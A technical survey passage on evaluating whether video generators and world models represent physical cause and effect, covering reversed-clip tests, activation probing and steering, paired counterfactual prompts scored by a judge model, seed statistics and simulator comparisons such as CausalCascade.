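The researchers don't fully explain the scores for everyday scenes. Eleven of the 13 models scored below 38%, whereas a model that couldn't tell the directions apart would nearly always score between 45% and 55% on 500 clips. HunyuanVideo scored 25.8%, so it assigned the reversed version a lower loss in about three quarters of the clips. Xie, Li and colleagues suggest that such models capture local smoothness but not the arrow of time, but that alone should produce a score near 50%. Reversal must also change something that systematically lowers the loss. The two LTX models, which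 compress video much more heavily than the others, did best on everyday scenes and animals, where the Wan models and HunyuanVideo did worst. This suggests that the score depends partly on how a model's encoder handles motion.

The CCI removes such effects if they are equally strong in both groups of clips. The two groups had nearly the same amount of motion, which makes equal strength more plausible. However, the CCI is a small difference between two noisy percentages. If about half the clips were causal, its standard error would be around three points, as large as the gap between people and the best model. The index can therefore separate clearly good models from clearly bad ones, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

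Two further checks supported the test. Both versions of a clip had the caption of the forward version, so the reversed clips might have scored badly only because they didn't match the text. When the researchers removed the captions for three models, the RSI fell by only 0.9 to 2.4 points. They also had 40 people compare videos from different models and choose the one with the more plausible cause and effect. Their ranking agreed with the combined RSI and CCI ranking on 65 of the 78 pairs of models, and both put Wan2.2-A14B first and Wan2.1-14B second. The combined ranking had almost no relation to aesthetic quality. It agreed with the number of parameters about as well as it agreed with people, so some of its agreement with people may reflect that larger models are better at most things.

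### Whether a reversed clip is a counterfactual

Xie, Li and colleagues call the reversed clips counterfactual samples, but they aren't counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The counterfactual to wiping the plate is the same plate in the same sink with no wiping, and the dirt should stay where it is. The reversed clip instead shows a cloth depositing dirt, and neither version shows what happens without the cloth. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they mean visible cause and effect, not interventions.

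Some events are also physically possible both forwards and backwards. YoCausal can't use Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls, because its motion looks nearly the same in reverse. A planet's orbit poses a similar problem, since the reversed path obeys the same law of gravity. If a model rates the forward version of an orbit as more likely, it has learned which direction such objects usually move.

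Even a perfect RSI would not guarantee that a model predicts the effects of actions correctly. Suppose a model has exactly learned the 1,000 clips of braking cars with hidden ice. It would assign almost no probability to cars that slide backwards out of a skid, so its RSI on those clips would be close to 100%. The model would have learned that the brake comes before the skid, as it does in every forward clip, but it would still misjudge the size of braking's effect and rank gentle and hard braking wrongly.

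In a simulated scene, test designers can break a single physical law, for example by making a ball vanish behind a screen, and leave the rest of the scene alone. This is a more precise violation than playing a video of a whole kitchen backwards. However, simulated scenes may look unlike anything in a model's training footage. LikePhys compares a model's denoising loss on physically valid and invalid versions of 12 simulated scenes. IntPhys 2 is larger, with 1,416 videos of possible and impossible events in 344 simulated scenes. The LikePhys and YoCausal rankings agree moderately (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), roughly as one would expect if the tests measure overlapping abilities. Both tests use the denoising loss, which requires access to the model's weights, so Google DeepMind could run them on Genie 4 but outsiders can't.

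### Reading physical quantities from the activations

A tester with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to predict a known fact about a video, such as a ball's speed. If the probe predicts the speed accurately on videos it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about speed in an easily readable form.

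Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, investigated whether video generators contain information about physics that doesn't show in the videos they produce. They ran the generation process backwards in 100 steps, from a clip to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded every layer's output along the way. They then trained probes to tell possible clips from impossible ones in two existing test sets, IntPhys and InfLevel.

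The probes were right for 81% of clips with Wan 1.3B, a fairly small generator, and for 71% with V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding model of the kind LeCun advocates. The same kind of probe got 50%, which is chance, when applied to the compressed video code that the generator takes as input. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself constructs the physical signal. Probes also recovered the starting position of a thrown ball almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.) However, accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when the researchers used 20 backward steps, although the reconstructed videos still looked faithful.

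Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three larger generators for exact quantities instead of a yes-or-no answer. They simulated rolling, colliding and flying balls, so they knew the true speed, momentum and gravity in each video. Gravity is a good test because it can't be read from a single picture. Probes on the activations for one short group of frames recovered gravity with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81, depending on the model, while probes on the clean input code for the same frames reached only 0.07 to 0.12. The information was mostly at the ball's position in the image, and a readout from just the 1 to 2% of activations around the ball was more accurate than a readout from all of them.

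The researchers also tested the probes in scenes they had not been trained on, with a soda can in place of the ball or a different floor, after rescaling the probes' output using ten new videos. The median R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. A probe that works well in one set of scenes may therefore have picked up something specific to those scenes.

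These results show that the activations contain the information, but the claim that generators "know more than they show" is much weaker than it sounds. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) points out that the network computes its activations from the clean input code, the prompt and random noise, so they can't contain more information about the clip's physics than the code and prompt do. The decoder can turn that code back into a video in which anyone could measure how fast a ball falls. So when a probe fails on the code, the information is still present, but in a form that is hard for the probe to extract.

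Ghorbani tested this on IntPhys. A linear probe on Wan 2.1's averaged input code performed at chance, as Esmati and colleagues had reported. Ghorbani then divided the picture into a four-by-four grid and computed how much each cell changed from one frame of the code to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. With this extra step, a linear probe could pick the possible video out of a matched pair 80% of the time. It classified single videos correctly only 62% of the time, so the network may still make the signal considerably easier to use.

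The main part of Ghorbani's study concerns models that generate moving human skeletons from text, where one can calculate the physics of every intermediate draft exactly. Ghorbani aimed to show that these models, too, contain hidden knowledge. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the finished movement's balance better than the balance calculated from the model's current draft did (an R² of 0.84 against 0.78). But when Ghorbani tuned a flexible readout for each, the draft predicted balance better than the layer, at 0.89 against 0.86, and adding the layer to the draft brought no improvement. Adding the layer did help predict how fast a jumping body would fall, raising R² from 0.35 to 0.43, but this advantage had nearly gone by 60% of the way through. Nobody has yet repeated this comparison in a video generator. Until someone does, a tester who wants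 early warning of bad physics should at least look at the half-finished video before building probes.

### Changing the activations

A quantity that can be read from a network's activations may still play no part in producing the video. The needle on a boiler's gauge follows the pressure closely, but pushing the needle doesn't change the pressure. To find out whether the network uses a quantity, researchers have to alter it in the activations and see whether the video changes. This is an intervention on the network, but not on anything in the scene.

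Some of these experiments measure the result with another readout from the model instead of a generated video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) altered the direction of motion encoded in a model's activations and checked the result with a separate probe. The average error fell from 83 to 12 degrees, but only when they changed about 20 directions in the activations together. Changing one to five had little effect. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) shifted a model's judgement of whether a video was physically plausible by adding a single vector. Both results provide information about how such models represent motion, but neither shows that these changes make a ball in a generated video move differently.

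Kneifl and colleagues did get that result by taking seeds for which a generated ball rolled left and pushing the activations towards the pattern for rolling right. In all three generators, this reversed the ball's direction more often than adding "rolls right" to the prompt, which worked for 30% of seeds in Wan and for 4% or fewer in the other two. Pushing towards the left, as a control, never made a ball roll right. They couldn't steer any other quantity this way, so for speed and gravity there is evidence only that they can be read from the activations. Their edit also had a separate component for each position in the video, so it may have worked partly by specifying where to draw the ball. That would make it weaker evidence that the model stores a variable it uses to work out the motion.

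Esmati and colleagues found that the layers where physical plausibility is easiest to read are often not the ones that influence it most. They disturbed one layer of Wan 1.3B at a time while it generated videos, and used their probes to measure how much less plausible the results became. Plausibility fell most when they disturbed layers around 3 to 5 of 30, but it was easiest to read at layer 22.

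*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can contain the right answer without using it. The researchers trained video generators on clips of a coloured weight bouncing on a spring, in which red weights always moved slowly and blue ones fast. They then had the models continue a video of a red weight moving fast. In many cases the weight slowed down, because the model based its speed on its colour.

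The researchers showed the network the same fast motion with a blue weight instead of a red one and compared the activations. Adding the difference to the activations for the red weight made the red weight move fast again. Four numbers described almost all of the useful change, and the researchers could predict them from the weight's position and velocity in the last observed frame. In 86% of new cases, an edit predicted this way restored the motion to roughly the correct frequency.

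The edit changed the video only up to a certain depth in the network, although the signal for the correct motion remained measurable up to the last layer. By that depth, the network had already copied the slow motion into the activations for future frames. A probe in a late layer would therefore have found the fast motion even though the model was about to generate a slow one. In one of the models, amplifying the signal eightfold at a single point where information passes from observed to future frames made 56% of the failures follow the correct motion.

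These worlds were small and artificial, and it is not known whether shortcuts in broadly trained models work the same way. Still, the colour shortcut resembles one Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls. In driving footage, the type of road could serve as a similar shortcut, since cars usually go faster on highways than on residential streets.

### Testing what a model learns from a few new examples

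Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give another reason to distrust ordinary probes. Several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the model relies on. They propose an "inductive bias probe", which involves training the model further on a small amount of data for a new task and seeing how it generalises. A model that relies on the true state of the world should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

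In the simplest version, the researchers write down the possible states, such as positions in a board game, and give each one a random label of 0 or 1. They train the model on a few labelled inputs, have it label others, and repeat this with new random labels. Two numbers summarise the results:

respecting state = share of pairs with the same state that get the same label

distinguishing state = share of pairs with different states that get different labels

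Both scores are necessary, because a model that labels everything 1 gets 100% on respecting state and 0% on distinguishing it. A model that learned the labels perfectly would also get 100% on respecting state, but only about 50% on distinguishing it, because two random labels agree half the time.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on the board game Othello. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces were. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move in a recorded game, but not to work out, for example, how many pieces each side has.

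In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, since the force follows directly from the masses and positions, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers fitted a formula to these predictions, they got a meaningless law of gravity that was different for each part of the data.

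The experiment shows why good predictions don't settle causal questions. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions is enough to predict where it will be next month, but not where it would go if the sun lost half its mass. A poor result doesn't quite prove that a network computes nothing equivalent to force, since it might do so in a form that a little extra training fails to bring out. Vafa and colleagues tested models of positions and game moves, and applying their method to a large video generator would require the ability to retrain it, which outsiders rarely have.

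### Two models that pass the same tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also produced two models that look nearly identical on ordinary videos but behave very differently when a cause appears without the feature that usually accompanies it. They trained one copy of the pretrained generator Wan 1.3B directly on the videos of slow red and fast blue weights. They trained another copy first on grey weights, where colour gave no clue to the speed, and then on the same coloured videos.

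On 128 new examples with the usual combinations of colour and speed, the copy trained directly on colour continued the motion correctly in 96.1% of cases, and the copy that began with grey weights did so in 93.8%. When colour and motion conflicted, the copy trained directly on colour was correct in only 9.4% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the copy that began with grey weights.

A realism score would have missed this, because a red weight can bounce slowly on a spring. Testing on more of the usual clips would have slightly favoured the wrong model. Likelihoods for those clips might not have helped either, since following the colour and following the motion give the same prediction in every one. Probing might have been misleading, because the correct motion was still present inside both copies when they failed, and an edit in an early enough layer could restore it in the output.

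The same limit applies to any score based only on situations where a cause always occurs together with another event. If cars in the test footage brake at red lights and only at red lights, a model that responds to the brake and a model that responds to the light can generate the same videos and assign them the same probabilities. Their predictions differ only when someone presses the brake at a green light or doesn't press it at a red one.

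## Changing one cause and comparing the two videos

The most direct way to test whether a model responds to the brake is to generate the same scene twice, once with the brake pressed and once without. In a paired test like this, the two videos have the same starting point and differ in one cause, and a judge scores them together.

### Setting up a pair

The starting frame should come from just before the action. If the car's nose is already dipping under braking, the frame partly determines what happens next. If the action is still several seconds away, the two videos can diverge for unrelated reasons before it begins. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) took frames from real driving and robot footage at the last moment before an action began. A single frame can't show speed, so their prompts also describe how the camera and the vehicles are moving. The two prompts in a pair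 differ only in their description of the action. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the camera car at the same speed, and the camera car then either accelerates aggressively or brakes hard.

Changing only one thing is difficult. Cai and colleagues rejected about 37% of their first drafts, mostly because the action didn't fit the picture or the wording didn't make clear what was supposed to differ. Some pairs needed an icy road where the real frame showed a sunny one, so the researchers used an image model to edit the frame. If an edit like this also moves a car or changes the light, the pair may differ in more than one way. Some video services use a language model to expand each prompt, which can also add differences that the tester doesn't see, so it is best to switch this off where possible.

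The prompt should describe the action but not its result. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for scenes in which a ball bounces off deflectors above a catch tray. When the prompt said that the ball would come to rest in the tray, six of the seven models showed it getting there in at least 98% of their videos. With a neutral prompt, that share fell by 33 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model. If a prompt mentions a skid, the test may therefore measure little more than whether the model can draw one.

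Clips on both sides of the comparison should also be the same length. The models that Li and colleagues tested stretched events to fill longer clips, which made gravity appear 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in a three-second clip than in an eight-second one. Comparing hard braking in a short clip with gentle braking in a long one could therefore show a large difference caused by clip length rather than braking.

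### Four checks on each pair

Cai and colleagues wrote 319 pairs of prompts, with frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving footage, and DROID, a collection of footage of robot arms handling objects. Nine models generated one video for each prompt, 5,742 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the judge, answering yes or no on four points. It agreed with human labels almost as often as people agreed with each other.

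| Check | What the two videos have to show | A failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Visibly different actions, as the prompts asked | The car keeps a constant speed in both |
| Physics | The same motion up to the action, then a physically sensible split | Gentle and hard braking follow the same path |
| Environment | The same background, camera view and bystanders | A green barrier appears in only one video |
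| Outcome | End states that differ in the predicted direction | A gripper that closes in mid-air still picks up the marker |

The judge also applied the first three checks to each video separately. A video fails on physics, for example, if an object melts or teleports. The outcome check applies only to the pair, because it concerns a difference between the two videos.

In the earlier red-light example, the model would fail the outcome check because the blue car stops with or without the brake, and it would fail the environment check because the van goes missing. Without separate checks, a tester could mistake the van's disappearance for an effect of the brake.

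The table gives pass rates in per cent. The paired score is the average of the four paired checks.

| Model | Physics, single video | Adherence, pair | Physics, pair | Environment, pair | Outcome, pair | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5 | 49.2 | 42.6 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 70.5 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
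| Kling 3.0 | 65.5 | 34.8 | 23.8 | 74.9 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.2 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 73.0 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 58.6 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 52.0 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 60.2 | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 64.4 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 10.7 | 27.0 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 11.3 | 22.7 |

Even the best score, 51.7%, slightly overstates how well the model did. A model that returned the same video twice despite the change would score 25%, because it would always pass the environment check and fail the other three. The four openly available models (Cosmos-Predict2, Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX) score close to 25%. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 45.1% of pairs, but its lead over Veo 3.1 is too small to be meaningful with 319 pairs.

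HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check in 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. In one overtaking task, all of its videos passed individually, but none of the pairs did. Cai and colleagues call this gap the contrastive bottleneck, meaning that a model can make two convincing videos that don't differ in the right way. Across all the models, the two videos followed the same trajectory in 90% of the failures on paired physics.

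The gap exaggerates how much the single-video checks miss, though, because a video can obey physics without following its prompt. HunyuanVideo carried out the prompted action in only 42.6% of its videos. Cai and colleagues also looked at the 314 pairs, out of 2,871 from the nine models, in which both videos passed every single-video check. Of these, 13.1% failed on paired physics and 8.3% (26 pairs) had the wrong outcome.

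Nearly all of the 2,159 wrong outcomes therefore came from pairs in which at least one video had failed a check by itself. A tester who examined each video carefully, including whether the action happened, would have had some warning of most of them. But the judge saw both videos when it scored each one, and a judge that saw only one at a time might have missed more failures. The 26 pairs are still a serious problem for anyone who plans with such a model, because neither video would reveal the error by itself.

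### Which causes the models respond to

Cai and colleagues sorted their pairs by the physical variable that changes. The last column is the average for all nine models.

| Variable | Example of a pair | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Gentle or hard braking | 40.4% |
| Spatial alignment | Gripper closes on the object or beside it | 30.9% |
| Material and medium | Gripping a wooden block or a sponge | 23.9% |
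| Obstacles | Clear lane or a cone in the way | 15.5% |
| Timing | Gripper closes before or after reaching the object | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | Braking on a dry or an icy road | 14.2% |

Cai and colleagues infer that models respond more to visible differences than to hidden physical properties. The models got the outcome right in 75.4% of pairs that contrasted hard and gentle acceleration, which obviously changes the motion, but in only 7.4% of pairs that changed an object's mass, which doesn't show in a picture. (Mass is also hidden in the simulator-made pairs of *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), where changing it leaves the first frame the same.) In one failure that Cai and colleagues illustrate, the model drew the snow on the road correctly but made the braking distance the same as on a dry road.

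Visibility doesn't fully explain these results. A starting frame doesn't show how hard a car is about to accelerate, though the result is easy to see. A cone is visible from the start, yet the pairs that changed the road layout had the right outcome only about 24% of the time. For gentle and hard braking the figure was about 32%, less than half that for acceleration, although both change the car's speed. Grok Imagine got all 14 pairs on how hard to accelerate right, but none of the 18 on braking to increase the distance to the car ahead. Whether the training footage contained many similar scenes may explain these differences as well as visibility does. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a model will get a particular action right.

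Another explanation is that text is a poor way to set a physical quantity. "Gentle" doesn't specify an exact amount, and captions probably seldom mention how slippery a road is. A model might then simulate friction reasonably well but fail to get the intended amount from the prompt. In about half of the wrong outcomes, something had already gone wrong earlier, such as the action not happening at all, so those cases are very weak evidence about whether the model can predict the action's effects. Li and colleagues cite previous studies in which stating physical parameters in the prompt barely changed the motion. However, conveying them through the starting frames barely changed it either.

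Cai and colleagues gave Grok Imagine prompts that stated the result as well as the action, for example that the gap to the car ahead would increase. Correct outcomes rose only from 45.1% to 52.0%. They conclude that the model often can't produce the right result even when the prompt states it. But if text is a weak control, adding more of it shouldn't help much either, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the text control is at fault. The small gain also contrasts with the catch tray, where naming the result worked extremely well. Text may be good for specifying where something ends up but bad for specifying force, weight or slipperiness.

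These scores therefore show how each model performs when it is controlled by text. A company whose simulator receives braking commands as numbers should repeat the test with those commands.

### Testing a whole rule automatically

*VACT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) automates the entire process, including the choice of causes. A language model reads a short scenario, such as something being thrown into a swimming pool. It lists causes that are either present or absent (the object is dense, large or fast) and outcomes (it sinks, it makes a splash), and writes a logical rule for each outcome. It then turns different combinations of causes into prompts, and a model that can process video answers yes-or-no questions about the resulting videos. Yang and colleagues made 60 sets of rules for 20 scenarios. Students who didn't know who had written the rules rated them slightly higher than a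 set written by people (3.73 against 3.65 out of 4).

The videos share no starting frame, and the wording of the prompts varies, so this method can't show whether everything the change shouldn't affect stayed the same. Its advantage is that it covers combinations of causes. One pair of videos might show that a stone makes a splash and a feather doesn't, but finding out whether density, size and speed each have the right effect takes several combinations. The method is also easy to extend, because nobody has to find footage or write prompts by hand.

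Yang and colleagues measured how often the video contains what the prompt asked for (text consistency), how much the outcomes vary when the causes stay the same (generation consistency), and how often the outcome follows the rule (rule consistency). They chose the prompts so that each outcome should occur in half of the videos. A model that puts a splash in every video therefore scores 50% on the splash rule.

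The ten models tested, which are now old, scored between 53% and 59% on rule consistency. Their outcomes varied little when the causes stayed the same, but this isn't reassuring because they also varied little when the causes changed. In three tests with a candle in wind or rain, the flame should have gone out 11, 10 and 10 times. In videos from Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, it went out 2, 0 and 3 times.

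Only 58% to 64% of the causes appeared as the prompt specified. When Yang and colleagues applied the rules to the causes visible in each video instead of the requested ones, accuracy rose to between 70% and 76%. This supports the view that some of the errors come from models not following the prompt.

But scoring the visible causes gives up the main advantage of an intervention, because the model determines the cause and the tester only observes it. If a model tends to draw heavy-looking objects whenever it draws a splash, its videos will follow the rule even if weight has no effect on its splashes. It is safer to report both scores and rely on the one for the causes the tester requested.

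### Newer models

Some newer models fail paired tests that change the starting frame but keep the prompt the same. Li and colleagues tested nine models, including Wan 3.0, MiniMax-H3 and LTX-2.5, on a ball that rolls down a track and meets a hump. The prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity, and only the height of the hump in the starting frame changed. The ball should get over a hump lower than its release point and turn back at a higher one, because it lacks the energy to climb higher than it started. In the generated videos, the ball crossed 43 of the 49 humps that were too high.

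The cause was visible and didn't have to be described, so neither hidden properties nor vague prompts can explain the failure. Four to six high humps per model are too few to rank the models, but the overall result is clear. Wan 2.2, the only model whose balls usually turned back, is one of the older models.

Other changes should make no difference to the physics. Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, rendered objects that fall, collide or pass behind something, and changed the camera position, the scene, the object or its colour. They compared the effect of each change with the difference that a new seed makes:

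sensitivity = average difference in quality when one factor changes ÷ average difference in quality between seeds

A value below 1 means the change had less effect than picking another seed. Models handled colour changes best, although for two of the weaker models these had at least as much effect as a new seed. Moving the camera had a large effect on every model, even though the event stayed the same. MiniMax-H3 did best overall, but only 36% of its videos met all the quality thresholds. It was the most consistent model when the object or its colour changed, but it was highly sensitive to changes in viewpoint and scene.

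This ratio compares the videos' quality scores, not the events in them. If a ball rolls left in one video and right in the other, but both look equally good, the ratio shows no difference. It is a useful warning sign, but a tester still has to check what happened in each video.

### How much of the difference is chance

Cai and colleagues generated only one video per prompt, so some of their pairs probably differed in the predicted direction because of chance differences between seeds. In about 210 of the wrong outcomes, the videos differed in the opposite direction. If all of these reversals were due to chance, chance should have produced about as many differences in the predicted direction, or roughly 30% of the 712 correct outcomes. Some of the reversals were probably systematic, which would make the true share lower.

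A tester should therefore begin with pairs that have the same prompt and different seeds. The tester should randomly label one video in each pair "hard braking" and the other "gentle braking", then give the pairs to the judge with the usual questions. If the judge finds that the "hard" car stopped sooner in 15 of 100 such pairs, the same finding in 20 of 100 real pairs is very weak evidence that changing the prompt had an effect.

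The next step is to repeat each arm. Suppose a tester generates 40 rollouts with hard braking and 40 with gentle braking, all from one starting frame and with different seeds. The car skids in 12 of the hard-braking rollouts and 4 of the gentle ones, or 30% against 10%, so the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.1 × 0.9/40) = 0.20 ± 0.17

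or about 3 to 37 points. The model very probably generates more skids under hard braking, but the effect could be slight or enormous. In the icy-road example, where the true effect was 22 points and the footage suggested −7.6, such a result would rule out the misleading answer without confirming the right one. With 10 rollouts per arm and the same rates, the interval would run from −14 to 54 points, and the tester couldn't even be confident of the direction.

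Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes far more rollouts:

n = 1.96² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.05² ≈ 461 per arm

The open models in Cai and colleagues' study took 20 to 40 minutes to generate each video on one workstation graphics card. At that speed, 922 rollouts would take between 300 and 600 hours and cover only one question about one starting frame. Measuring the stopping distance in metres, instead of only recording whether the car skidded, usually provides more information per rollout.

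Hundreds of rollouts from one crossing also don't show how the model will behave at another. To draw conclusions about crossings in general, it is better to use many starting frames with a few rollouts each, and to calculate the uncertainty from the differences between frames. Yang and colleagues found that 10 samples on each side of a rule were enough to tell two models apart when results were averaged over 60 sets of rules, but 10 samples are far too few to establish a single effect.

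A benchmark's overall score can be stable across seeds even when individual events vary much more. In *EVEWorld* (2026), a model's overall score differed by at most 0.68 points across five seeds. *WorldWeave* (2026) reports on five scenes with five seeds each. Its image-quality scores varied by less than 1% from seed to seed, while two event-based scores varied by 16% and 28%. Some of that variation may have come from the judge.

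The spread across seeds also isn't a reliable estimate of real-world odds. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scenes with known odds, such as dice and roulette, running each scene with 32 seeds. Most combinations of model and scene produced clearly wrong frequencies, although 32 runs can reliably detect only large errors. In Veo 3.1's videos, the die landed on the same face whenever the result was readable. So if a car skids in 30% of rollouts, the tester has measured how often the model generates a skid from that frame, but real cars may skid much more or less often.

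### What a shared seed holds fixed

When the software allows it, both videos in a pair can use the same seed. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, write each step of an interactive model as

next frame = G(past frames, action, noise)

where G is the trained model and the noise contains every random number used in that step. If the past frames and the noise are the same in both videos, any difference must come from the action. This only works if the system is reproducible, which is easy to check by running the same action with the same seed twice. Outsiders usually can't control the noise inside a closed service, and Li and colleagues limited their shared-seed comparisons to models with downloadable weights.

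A shared seed can also make the estimate more precise. Suppose the 40 hard-braking and 40 gentle rollouts use the same 40 seeds. If b seeds give a skid only under hard braking and c seeds give one only under gentle braking, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/40)/40

If the four seeds that skid under gentle braking also skid under hard braking, b is 8 and c is 0, and the interval shrinks to about 8 to 32 points. If no seed skids under both, b is 12 and c is 4, and the interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, which is slightly wider than the interval with unrelated seeds. Sharing seeds narrows the interval only when a seed tends to have the same effect in both arms.

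Reusing the same noise may not keep the rest of the scene the same, because noise that produces a wet patch in one video may produce a shadow in the other once the action has changed the picture. Ma and colleagues argue that the model's own rollouts allow an exact version of Pearl's counterfactual procedure, since the noise is recorded and doesn't have to be inferred. This is right about the model as software, but it is still doubtful whether the noise represents hidden facts such as ice.

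Changing a prompt can also alter the video for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning. A control pair helps detect this. It uses the same seed and two prompts that differ only in wording, such as "brakes hard" and "applies the brakes hard". If the van at the kerb moves as much after the rewording as after a real change in braking, its movement is not evidence that the model has linked the van to the brake.

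Shared noise is most useful for checking that unaffected things stay the same. Ma and colleagues propose using a simulator to mark the parts of each frame that the action could have affected, and counting any difference elsewhere as an error. So far they have demonstrated this only in a small grid world. They note that the method fails when the action moves the camera, because the whole picture changes. That happens in any driver's-eye view as soon as the car brakes. A tester then has to compare objects instead of pixels, for example by checking that the van is still at the kerb and the white car is still in its lane.

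## Comparing the response with a physics simulator

A judge who compares two generated videos usually knows only roughly how they should differ, for example that a car should take longer to stop on ice. A physics simulator can run the same scene with and without the ice and show how far the car slides in each case, when it stops and what it hits. Real footage can't show both outcomes, because nobody can film the same moment again with only one thing changed.

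Someone has to build every scene for a simulator, and the result looks like computer graphics, which may differ from most of a model's training footage. A judge is enough to check whether harder braking shortens the stopping distance on a dry road. A simulator is worth these drawbacks when a tester needs to know how large an effect should be, or which of many objects it should reach.

### Chains of events in Blender

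*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* introduces CausalCascade, a benchmark about effects that pass from one object to the next. It has 50 scenes, built in the 3D program Blender, with a total of 954 solid objects. In one scene, a small red ball rolls along a seesaw and tips it, sending a blue ball into a row of dominoes. The dominoes fall over, while a large orange ball farther away stays where it is.

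The researchers drew a graph of each chain, with an arrow from every event to the events it directly causes. The graphs contain 267 events and 226 arrows and yield 872 questions with fixed answers. Some ask whether an event occurs, whether it leads directly to another, which of two events comes first, or how the chain ends. Others ask whether objects multiply, change shape or jump, and whether the camera stays still. An automated judge assesses accuracy, and a model's event score is its average across these kinds of question.

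They also made 2,832 variants by changing one object at a time and simulating the scene again. They deleted the object (326 variants), moved it (747), resized it (290) or changed its mass by a factor of up to 100 (1,469). Before looking at any generated videos, they chose to score 225 pairs in which the change had a clear consequence later in the chain.

Nine openly available models received the first frame and a prompt. The plainest prompt listed the objects with their masses and friction but mentioned no events, and a longer one added the event that starts the chain. The fullest prompt dropped the list and described the whole chain in ordinary prose. Both videos in a pair used the plainest prompt and the same seed.

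### Measuring the motion

The scoring reuses the motion maps from Physics-IQ. A program marks every pixel whose brightness differs from a slowly updated background, and then compares the marked pixels in the generated video with those in the simulation. There are two main ways to do this:

spatial overlap = pixels that move at any time in both videos ÷ pixels that move at any time in either

strict overlap = average over frames of (pixels moving in both videos ÷ pixels moving in either)

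The strict average leaves out frames in which nothing moves in either video. Suppose a simulated ball rolls through cells A, B, C and D, one per frame. The generated ball spends two frames in A, then moves to B and C. Both balls pass through A, B and C, three of the four cells, so the spatial overlap is 0.75. They are in the same cell only in the first frame, so the strict overlap is 0.25.

For a pair of videos, the program sorts the motion into three groups: motion that the change stopped, motion that it started, and motion present both before and after. It does this for the simulated pair and the generated pair, and then compares the groups:

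Effect = (stopped motion in both pairs + started motion in both pairs) ÷ (stopped motion in either pair + started motion in either pair)

Preserve = shared motion in both pairs ÷ shared motion in either pair

In the invented grid below, a ball rolls through A, B and C, and a rail guides it into dominoes at D, E and F. Without the rail, the ball continues straight into G. A square marks a cell where something moves at some point.

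| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, rail in place | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | |
| Simulator, rail deleted | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | ■ |
| Model, rail in place | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | |
| Model, rail deleted | ■ | ■ | | ■ | | | ■ |

In the simulator, deleting the rail stops the motion in D, E and F and starts motion in G. In the model's videos, it stops the motion in C and E and starts motion in G. The two pairs agree on E and G, out of the five cells that change in either pair, so Effect is 2/5, or 0.4. The cells that move both with and without the rail are A, B and C in the simulator and A, B and D in the model's videos. The pairs have A and B in common, out of four cells in total, so Preserve is 2/4, or 0.5.

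The two scores have to be read together. Suppose another model matches the simulator perfectly with the rail in place but generates the same video when the rail is gone. Its Effect score is 0, but its Preserve score is 3/6, the same 0.5 as before.

### What the nine models got right

The table shows averages over the nine models. The last two columns show the strict overlap recalculated after a program adjusts the generated video's timing, either by shifting and stretching the whole video or by also stretching individual parts of it.

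| Prompt | Event score | Spatial overlap | Strict overlap | Strict, whole video adjusted | Strict, parts adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Scene and first event | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Narrated chain | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.104 |

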